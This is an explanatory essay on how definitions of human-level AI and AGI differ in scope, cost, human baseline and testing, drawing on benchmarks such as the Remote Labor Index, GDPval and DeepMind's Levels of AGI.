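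| Definition | How much | Of what | How well | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | A fraction | Jobs | Acceptably | Not mentioned |
| HLMI (2012-13) | Most | Professions | As well as a typical human | Not mentioned |
| HLMI (from 2016) | Every | Tasks | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every | Occupations | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
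| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Most | Economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not mentioned |

### Most work, or all of it

If a definition requires machines to do every task, one especially hard task is enough to delay the date they meet it. If machines could do everything except tune pianos, HLMI in the 2016 sense would not have arrived, although almost everything people expect from it would have. A definition with "most" instead of "every" avoids this problem but needs a way to count tasks.

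Imagine a town with 60 cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who each earn $100,000. A machine that can do all the engineering but no cleaning covers one of the town's two occupations and does the jobs of 40% of the workers. Measured by pay, it does 69% of the town's economically valuable work, because the engineers earn $4 million of the $5.8 million in total wages.

The answer also depends on when someone measures the value of the work. Once the machine does engineering for next to nothing, engineering may make up little of the town's spending, and cleaning may become most of the economically valuable work. The machine would then fail the Charter's definition even though it was as capable as before. A fixed list of jobs from a particular year would solve this, but the result would depend on the year chosen. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and machines now do most of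 what they did, so machines already do most of the work on a list from that year. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" keeps a tractor from qualifying as AGI, but it doesn't settle which year's work counts.

### From tasks to occupations

Doing most tasks is very different from doing most occupations. Suppose every occupation consists of 20 tasks, and machines can do 95% of all tasks, with the failures scattered at random. The share of occupations in which they can do everything is then:

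0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a machine that can do 95% of tasks could take over only about a third of occupations. It would need to do 96.6% of tasks to take over half of occupations, and at 99% it would still fall short in nearly one in five. This calculation treats failures as random, but real failures cluster by occupation. A machine without hands fails at many of a plumber's tasks and few of a translator's, so it could take over more occupations than the calculation implies. Still, most occupations mix different kinds of work, and a machine that can do most tasks may be unable to do all the tasks in one of them.

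Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. He points out that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Machines can also reduce the need for workers without doing what the workers did. A chapter published by the OECD argues that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying people's part in it, so whether an AI has human-level abilities may be irrelevant to its usefulness. A supermarket self-checkout, for example, can't pick up a melon and scan it as a cashier does, but the shop needs fewer cashiers because customers scan their own. Nobody would call the self-checkout human-level, and the word "unaided"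 in the 2016 definition rightly excludes it.

### Haircuts, waiters and microscopes

The awkward cases from AI Impacts are a good way to find out how these definitions differ in practice.

If machines replaced every hairdresser by offering haircuts that were very cheap but slightly worse in some respects, and customers accepted them, hairdressing would count as a job that machines can do under Nilsson's test. It would not count under Müller and Bostrom's definition if the haircuts were worse than a typical hairdresser's, but this would matter little because the definition only covers most professions. The strangest result comes from the 2016 version of HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper at every task. Because these machines are only cheaper, HLMI would not have arrived even if machines had replaced workers in every other job in the same way.

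Reading "better" in the 2016 definition as better value for money would make "and more cheaply" redundant. The Charter's verb "outperform" could also mean either better quality or better value for money, and no second clause clarifies which.

The diners who insist on a human waiter are less of a problem. Machines could meet any definition with "most" in it despite these diners, and the 2016 wording explicitly excludes their preference, as it does the jury example. AI Impacts thinks it would be too strict to require that machines replace people in every economically useful skill, because a few customers loyal to human workers make little difference.

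The limits of that exclusion are unclear. Fans still pay to watch people play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. Many patients would want a person to tell them they have cancer. Setting aside all such preferences would narrow "every task" to the tasks for which nobody minds who does them. Some preferences for people are also judgements about quality. A patient may ask for a human nurse because nurses are human, or because nurses notice things that the machine misses. The definition excludes only the first reason, but the patient may not know which one applies.

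The microscope that a laboratory values more than a worker meets none of the definitions in the table, because it doesn't do anybody's job. The Charter uses "valuable" to describe the work, not the machine. Likewise, if an AI company reports billions in revenue from a program that people use as a tool, those sales alone don't make the program human-level.

### What machines could do and what people let them do

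Feasible work is work that machines could do if someone chose to use them. Adoption comes later and depends on laws, contracts, habits and how long it takes to reorganise a company. The questions in the 2016 surveys are explicitly about feasibility. Nilsson's test and the Charter are also about what machines can do, though less explicitly.

A forecast about feasibility can therefore come true without any visible change in employment, which makes it harder to check, because job statistics measure adoption. Job losses don't prove that machines match workers either, since employers may replace workers with machines that do the job worse, as in the example of the cheap haircuts.

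Adopting AI can even create paid work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as the use of AI grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, larger budgets don't show whether a machine could have done a freelancer's project alone, which someone would have to test by giving the project to a machine.

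### At any cost, or at the cost of a person

AI Impacts distinguishes two meanings of "human-level" AI. The first is AI that can do what a person does, at any cost and speed. The second is AI that can replace a person, which means it is as cheap as a person and works in the same situations. Grace (2015) wrote in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate concepts for them. AI that meets only the first definition could plausibly come years earlier and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

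The right choice depends on what someone wants to predict. A single machine that is very expensive to run could still alarm governments, or acquire resources illicitly and do great damage. But it would not affect wages or make the economy grow much faster, because hardly anyone could afford to use it.

AI Impacts mentions a system that costs $10 billion a year to run. To compete with a worker who costs $100,000, it would have to become 100,000 times cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a rate for this calculation. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, and estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. The number of years, t, then follows from:

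13ᵗ = 100,000, so t = ln 100,000 / ln 13 ≈ 4.5

The two meanings of "human-level" would then give dates four and a half years apart.

Roodman and Bye got their rate by finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks at different times. One benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

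The rate varies by subject. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles, which would lengthen the wait to between five and six years, and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, which would shorten it to about four. The rate also slows over time. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declined smoothly over those two years and then stayed at 4.7, the wait for the $10 billion system would be roughly five and a half to six years.

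There are good reasons to doubt that even this slower rate would apply to whole jobs. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A cheaper model that matches an older one on a science exam may not match it on other tasks, particularly if its developers trained it for that kind of exam.

A job also has costs besides computing. Suppose a model drafts a contract for $50 and checking it takes another $50 of a lawyer's time. If the model becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls only from $100 to about $54. Cheaper computing can't bring the total below $50 until the client trusts the draft without a check. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of checking "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the cost of computing.

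The early 75-fold rate may have little to do with technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. If most of the $10 billion went on chips and electricity, there would be no such premium for competitors to remove. AI Impacts adds that an early system might be much slower than a person, which a lower price alone would not fix. Four and a half years is therefore a reasonable guess for the computing bill, but probably too short for everything an employer would have to pay for.

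### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much paid work AI can do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how the developers collected 550 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the work the freelancer delivered, and the time and cost. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less.

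An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. For each project, three human experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

When the benchmark came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best agent thus went from completing about 6 of 240 projects to about 38 in less than a year. With so few projects, a standard calculation shows that Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well do better.

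Part of the increase came from giving agents more time, more software and a reviewer. The earliest agents had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Better models probably account for most of the gain, though. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and better software than the earliest agents, but still scored only about 4%.

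The failures illustrate the standard better than the percentages do. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs were crude and a jeweller would not have accepted it. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen, untextured mass.

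Cases like that bathroom are also why the developers still pay people to judge the work. They built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human experts about older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the experts' figure. Catching the fake picture requires opening the 3D file and looking around, which AI agents are still bad at. Anyone applying Nilsson's word "acceptably" has to decide who judges the work, because the result here depended heavily on that choice.

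Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a video game as it was being played, both quick jobs for a skilled person. A standard of "every task" may therefore take longer to meet, because the last tasks AI learns to do may be small ones that nobody expected to be a problem.

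The benchmark also bears on the question of cost. The Center for AI Safety capped its spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, so a successful project usually cost much less than the freelancer had charged. But failed attempts cost money too. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost:

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

This is more than the average freelancer's price, even before counting the work of checking which projects are acceptable. The real figure is lower, because many attempts stay under the cap and a sensible client would only give the model work it tends to do well. Still, these systems are almost the reverse of the $10 billion machine, because they are cheap to run but not yet good enough. If they become reliable at a type of project, they will probably be cheaper than the freelancer from the first day. They would then reach human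 level at any cost and human level at human cost at almost the same time for that type of work.

### Office work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers ordinary office tasks. OpenAI chose 44 occupations done mainly on computers from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. According to Epoch AI, an expert sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional.

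A third benchmark, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, consists of tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs in a messy set of files that includes other clients' documents.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | Human experts | 15.8% (July 2026) |
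| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks from 3 professions | 2 hours | An AI with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. With the same share of ties, a second, equally good professional in the model's place would win as often as lose and score about 57%, so the experts on the whole preferred the model's work. On these tasks, the model met Müller and Bostrom's standard of doing at least as well as a typical human.

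The same generation of models did very poorly on the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%, compared with 71% on GDPval, though not at identical settings. Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals on paid work. But GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards video, audio and 3D design, partly because its developers needed work that judges could inspect by looking or listening. A reader of the Charter could therefore say that by February 2026 AI had already reached its standard or had barely started, depending on whether they had GDPval or freelance design in mind.

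Neither set of tasks represents the whole economy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out physical work, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring, or that take a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three benchmarks the agent gets one set of instructions and returns finished work. Real employees ask what the client meant, show a draft and revise it, and keep company policies in mind. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even very high scores would not mean machines could take over whole professions. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as programmers now do.

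Later tests have made it harder to compare models with people. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866. The rating is calculated like a chess player's, from comparisons between models, so it shows which model is ahead but not whether any of them equals a professional. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The omission is surprising because GDPval is OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable work, and the company announced an "AGI era" at the model's launch.

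GDPx, a benchmark released in November 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, but it is not meant to represent the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That is sensible for an investor who wants to know where the best models will make money, but wrong for anyone testing the Charter's definition, since the work of officials and estate agents is economically valuable too.

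### One employer's own work

Researchers at Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a real job: the researchers' own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the background and use the same tools as Epoch's staff, and the researchers judged the results as they would a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

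A score of 65% means that the models satisfied about two thirds of the items on the researchers' marking scheme, not that they could do two thirds of an employee's job. An article with a good structure, clear prose and a wrong number in the main chart might score higher than that, and Epoch still couldn't publish it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next models, and none of the six met the standard for an employee. The test's eleven tasks come from one small research group and cover far less of the economy than GDPval does. But the test is a better guide to whether a machine could hold a particular job, because an employer has to deal with the third of the requirements that the models don't meet.

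## Which people is it compared with?

An employer can compare a machine with the person who would otherwise do the job. Someone predicting when AI will reach human level in general has to choose a comparison, such as a typical adult, a trained worker, the best living expert, or all the experts working together.

On a hypothetical medical diagnosis exam with 100 cases, a typical adult might get 20 right, a typical family doctor 55, the best diagnostician in the world 85, and a panel of specialists who discuss each case 95. A program that gets 70 right is above human level if "human" means the typical adult or the family doctor, but below it if it means the best diagnostician or the panel.

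A real exam produced the same ambiguity in 2023. David Rein and his colleagues tested GPQA, the science exam that Epoch AI later used to track prices, on two groups of people. Those who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got about 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got about 34%, even with free use of the internet. GPT-4 scored about 39%, slightly better than one group of highly educated people and much worse than the other.

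### Baselines that rest on very few people

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a chosen group of people on the tasks given to the machine. Published baselines differ a lot in who those people were, and some involve no measurement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with people on several tests in one chart. The people are generalist doctors without access to a search engine for one test, and subject experts for another. For a set of office tasks and a set of household chores for robots, the human score is assumed to be 100%, on the grounds that people do such things routinely. Real office workers make mistakes, so they might well score below 100%. According to the chart's notes, scores should not be compared across tests.

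The original human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 depended on a single person. The benchmark is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and the aim is to finish each level in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was the second-best human result. If ten people finish a level in 12, 15, 24, 26, 28, 30, 33, 36, 40 and 50 actions, the baseline is 15. A machine that needs 20 actions falls short, although it did better than eight of the ten people.

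Luck made this worse, because players sometimes have to guess at the start of a game, and one good guess could set the standard for everyone else. The scoring also capped each level at 100%, so someone who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, however easily they beat it on the others. Even the best test taker could miss the "human" score. ARC Prize has since made the baseline less sensitive to unusual performances.

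### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's position paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a scale. It reviews nine earlier definitions, including one that described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues objected that this definition leaves open which tasks and which people. Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise it, co-wrote the paper.

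From the review they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. Judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. A system doesn't need human-like thought, consciousness or feelings.
2. Count both generality and performance. A program that will attempt any sum or piece of code but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough.
3. Count mental tasks and leave out physical ones. The mental tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
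4. Judge what a system could do if people used it, whether or not anyone does.
5. Test it on things that people value in real life, including artistic and social ones, even if they are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam.
6. Describe stages along the way, as engineers do with levels of driving automation, instead of a single finishing line.

The framework classifies systems by depth and breadth. Depth, or performance, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given depth. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group.

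| Level | Depth | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
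| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Level 1 overall. The ratings were approximate because no standard set of tasks existed. Morris and colleagues did not propose one or specify what share of the tasks a system has to pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are also better at some tasks than others.

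"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes from task to task. For English writing, it is people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for any one task, since comparing a translation program with people who don't know the language would be pointless. But it makes Level 2 much harder than it sounds. Take a town of 1,000 adults in which 50 can write computer programs. A machine at the median of those 50 is better than 25 programmers and all 950 people who can't program, which puts it ahead of 97.5% of the town. Competent AGI has to do about as well in accounting, Portuguese and contract law, which nobody in the town can do.

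Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own comparison group. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Their table requires an Expert system to be better than 90% of people who can draw, which is much harder to claim for a program that often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

The scale is still useful for sorting other definitions. Morris and colleagues place the 2023 claim that language models were already AGI at Emerging, Legg's older definition at Competent, and OpenAI's Charter at Exceptional. The Charter's placement is debatable, because if its "humans" are typical workers, it would fall nearer Competent, two levels lower.

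### What DeepMind's researchers have said since

The framework itself has changed little, apart from a new name for Level 4, originally "Virtuoso". But several of its authors have moved away from giving each system a single rating. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a profile that shows where a model is expert and where it fails at things most people find simple. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compare a system with a stated sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties.

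Legg now distinguishes two kinds of AGI by the people a machine has to match. In the podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. A lower bar would include machines that fail at things everyone expects of a person, and a much higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. The Decoder reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

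Minimal AGI and full AGI are easy to confuse. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report on a *Financial Times* interview, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The report also cites DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which sounds much more like full AGI.

The top of the scale has also shifted. Level 5 in the 2023 framework means doing better than any individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. That is a harder standard, because a machine could outperform every individual chemist and still be less capable than a pharmaceutical company. Legg says in the podcast that every definition of superintelligence he has come up with has had significant problems.

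### Why the first human-level machine would be mostly superhuman

Even if everyone agreed to use a typical adult as the standard, a machine at least as good as that adult at everything would not resemble one. Grace argued in 2015 that if an AI's skills improve at different rates, by the time the slowest skill reaches the human standard, the others will be far past it. For example, a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic.

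In a made-up example, a typical adult scores 100 on each of five skills, and the machine improves at each by a fixed amount every year.

| Skill | Year 0 | Gain per year | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 150 | 30 | 300 | 450 |
| Translation | 100 | 20 | 200 | 300 |
| Programming | 80 | 20 | 180 | 280 |
| Planning a long project | 40 | 12 | 100 | 160 |
| Learning on the job | 20 | 8 | 60 | 100 |
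| Average | 78 | 18 | 168 | 258 |

The machine first matches the adult at all five skills in year 10, when it is already 1.6 to 4.5 times as good at four of them. Its average passed 100 soon after the end of year 1, so someone who went by the average would have announced human-level AI almost nine years before someone who waited for the weakest skill. The machine never has roughly the abilities of a person, which is why Grace thought the term misleading.

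The argument depends on skills improving unevenly, and so far they have. Legg says that AI systems know about 150 languages, more than any person. But he said in late 2025 that they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, and could misjudge which of two cars in a picture was really bigger if one was further away. He expects them to reach professional level and beyond in areas such as programming and mathematics while researchers are still fixing these weaknesses.

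The gap could be smaller than in the table, for two reasons. Developers who wanted a human-level machine could concentrate on its worst skills. Some skills also have a ceiling. An adult reads a shopping list without mistakes, so a machine could do it faster or more cheaply, but not four times as well. Neither reason applies to skills such as mathematics, where a machine can be much better than a typical adult and companies have good reasons to keep improving it.

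### How many people are human-level?

People are uneven as well. Suppose there are ten mental abilities and human level means being above the median on all of them. Half of all people pass on any one ability. If the abilities were independent, so that being good at one said nothing about the others, the share who pass on all ten would be:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

In a school of 1,000 pupils, you would expect about one to pass.

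Real abilities are not independent, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The strength of that tendency is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated abilities and 1 for abilities that always go together. If every pair of abilities has the same correlation and scores follow bell curves, the results are:

| Correlation between abilities | Share of people above the median on all ten |
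|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 50% |

The 9.1% is exactly 1 in 11. Each ability can be treated as the sum of a part that all ten share and a part of its own, both drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. A person passes if the shared part is large enough to make up for the lowest of the ten separate parts. This means that the shared part, with its sign reversed, must be the lowest of eleven random numbers, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest.

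Psychologists usually find moderate correlations between mental tests, so the true share of people above the median on all ten faculties is probably not far from one in ten. Even perfect correlation could not raise it above half. In the profiles they propose, Burnell and colleagues describe a machine above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of their human sample. The machine does so on each faculty, but the people it matches differ from one faculty to the next, and most of the sample would not score above the median on all ten.

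A common complaint is that definitions of AGI exclude most humans. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* gives the example of a program that wins at the board game Diplomacy, but not against the best players. If failing to beat the best players counts against the program, human level means being the best at everything, and no human is human-level. The complaint is correct, and it applies to much less demanding definitions too. Requiring someone to be above average at ten things rules out about nine people in ten. Requiring the 99th percentile on all ten would rule out at least 99 in 100, however strongly the abilities are correlated.

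Even Legg's minimal AGI has this problem, although he chose the bar to avoid it. He would test a machine on a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, that people can typically do, and a single failure would disqualify it. A team would then spend a month or two looking for any other such task that it fails. Suppose 99% of people can do each task, and that failures are independent. The share of people who could do all of 1,000 tasks is:

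0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one person in 23,000. The real share would be higher, because people who fail one task are more likely to fail others, but a typical person would still be likely to fail at least one. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a system to fail some of the tasks.

A definition that excludes most people has a serious fault if it is meant to say what general intelligence is, because people are the standard example of it. The exclusion matters much less if the definition is used to forecast changes in work. A hospital doesn't expect its surgeons, accountants and cooks to do each other's jobs, but a machine that could replace any of them would have to match each one at their own job. It therefore makes sense to require more of the machine than of any one employee.

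### Parity with graduate students

On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2016) asked *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, using the modest word "parity" for a high standard. In the proposed contest, a machine competes against three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to all four contestants for two hours and try to choose questions that favour the humans. Everyone can use the internet, but nobody can consult another person. Someone with no stake in the result marks the answers without knowing whose they are, and the machine has to outscore at least two of the three students.

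A machine exactly as good as the students would be equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so it would pass half the time. Very few people are as good as these students. A typical adult would almost certainly lose to all three, and so fail a test of "parity" with humans. A reader of *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* called the test "a pretty high bar".

The test is also narrow in some ways, since two hours of questions can't show whether a machine could hold a job for a year, learn from a colleague or finish a thesis. The interviewers can partly make up for this because they are free to look for whatever the machine does badly. In late November 2025, the page's forecast, based on about 2,800 forecasters, was a 96% chance that a machine would pass before 2040. That forecast is about a machine that rivals promising young scientists in an exam, not one that can do everything an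 ordinary person can.

### Is "human" a fixed standard?

Some critics think that no choice of people would make the term precise. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture, upbringing and the tools they have. Human abilities also change over time. Two hundred years ago most of the world's adults could not read, so a machine that read a simple letter aloud would have been above the median, but today it would not.

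The obvious reply is to name the sample. "As tall as the median of these 2,000 adults, measured last year" specifies a height, while "as tall as a person" does not. Burnell and colleagues take this approach with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, which is more definite than the "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Naming a sample doesn't prove that it is the right one, but it lets people who prefer different samples see that this is what they disagree about.

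Majumdar also objects that people would not be a good standard of generality even if everyone agreed on a sample. Human abilities suit the particular world people live in, and people fail at long sums that any computer can do. This is true, but it counts only against using "human-level" to mean "able to solve any problem". Someone who wants to know when machines will match people doesn't need people to be perfectly general. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI have no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Stating a human sample and the test conditions helps to specify these.

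Tools are the hardest condition to settle. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the machine, so that a memory test doesn't compare a person's recall with an internet search. Morris and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should perhaps have to beat a driver whose car has modern safety systems, since that is who it would replace. By the same reasoning, a program that writes software should have to beat a programmer who uses AI. But then the human baseline rises with every new model, and a machine could outperform every unaided programmer yet never outperform the programmers who use it.

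## Can a battery of tests settle the question?

Even with a named sample of people and agreed rules about tools, someone has to choose what to test. The tasks can come from jobs or from the work of psychologists, who have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to measure them. Two groups have tried to use that work to turn "human-level" into a set of scores. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led one in 2025, and Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026.

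### How psychologists separate mental abilities

Nobody can observe a mental ability directly, so psychologists infer it from patterns in test results. Suppose 500 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, solving mazes and rotating shapes in the mind. Those who do well on vocabulary nearly always do well on general knowledge, and those who are good at mazes are nearly always good at rotating shapes. The link between vocabulary and mazes is much weaker. The simplest explanation is that the four tests measure two abilities, one verbal and one spatial. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups of related tests among dozens.

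Even when the correlation between scores on two mental tests is weak, it is usually positive. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, contributes to performance on every mental test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is something real in the brain or only a useful summary, like a price index, which summarises prices without causing them.

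Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in three levels. The top level is general intelligence. The middle level consists of broad abilities such as working memory, processing speed and reasoning about new problems. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or linking a face to a name. Almost all the major intelligence tests now follow this scheme, although it has critics and its list of broad abilities has changed.

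### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten abilities based on CHC theory, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop. Each ability makes up 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper leaves out physical skills, and its score isn't meant to predict whether a machine could replace workers.

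General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. For common sense, a system has to score more than 85% on a test of everyday physics and more than 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, without looking anything up. There is no partial credit. For science, it needs a top mark in only two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American pupils take for university credit. Often a fifth of candidates or fewer get a top mark.

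For many other abilities, the paper describes a task and gives a few examples, but whoever runs the test has to judge the result, so two graders could give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because a fixed set of questions rarely covers the whole ability, and developers can train a model on those questions. They advise graders to rephrase questions and check whether the score drops.

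| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
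| Working memory | Pick out the made-up words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
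| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, all of which a model can learn largely from text. It got no points for storing new memories, because it could not keep what it learned in one conversation and use it days later. On retrieval, it got points for producing ideas quickly but none for accuracy. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of very specific facts. It was fast at reading, writing and sums, but its speed score is low because it got no points for tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

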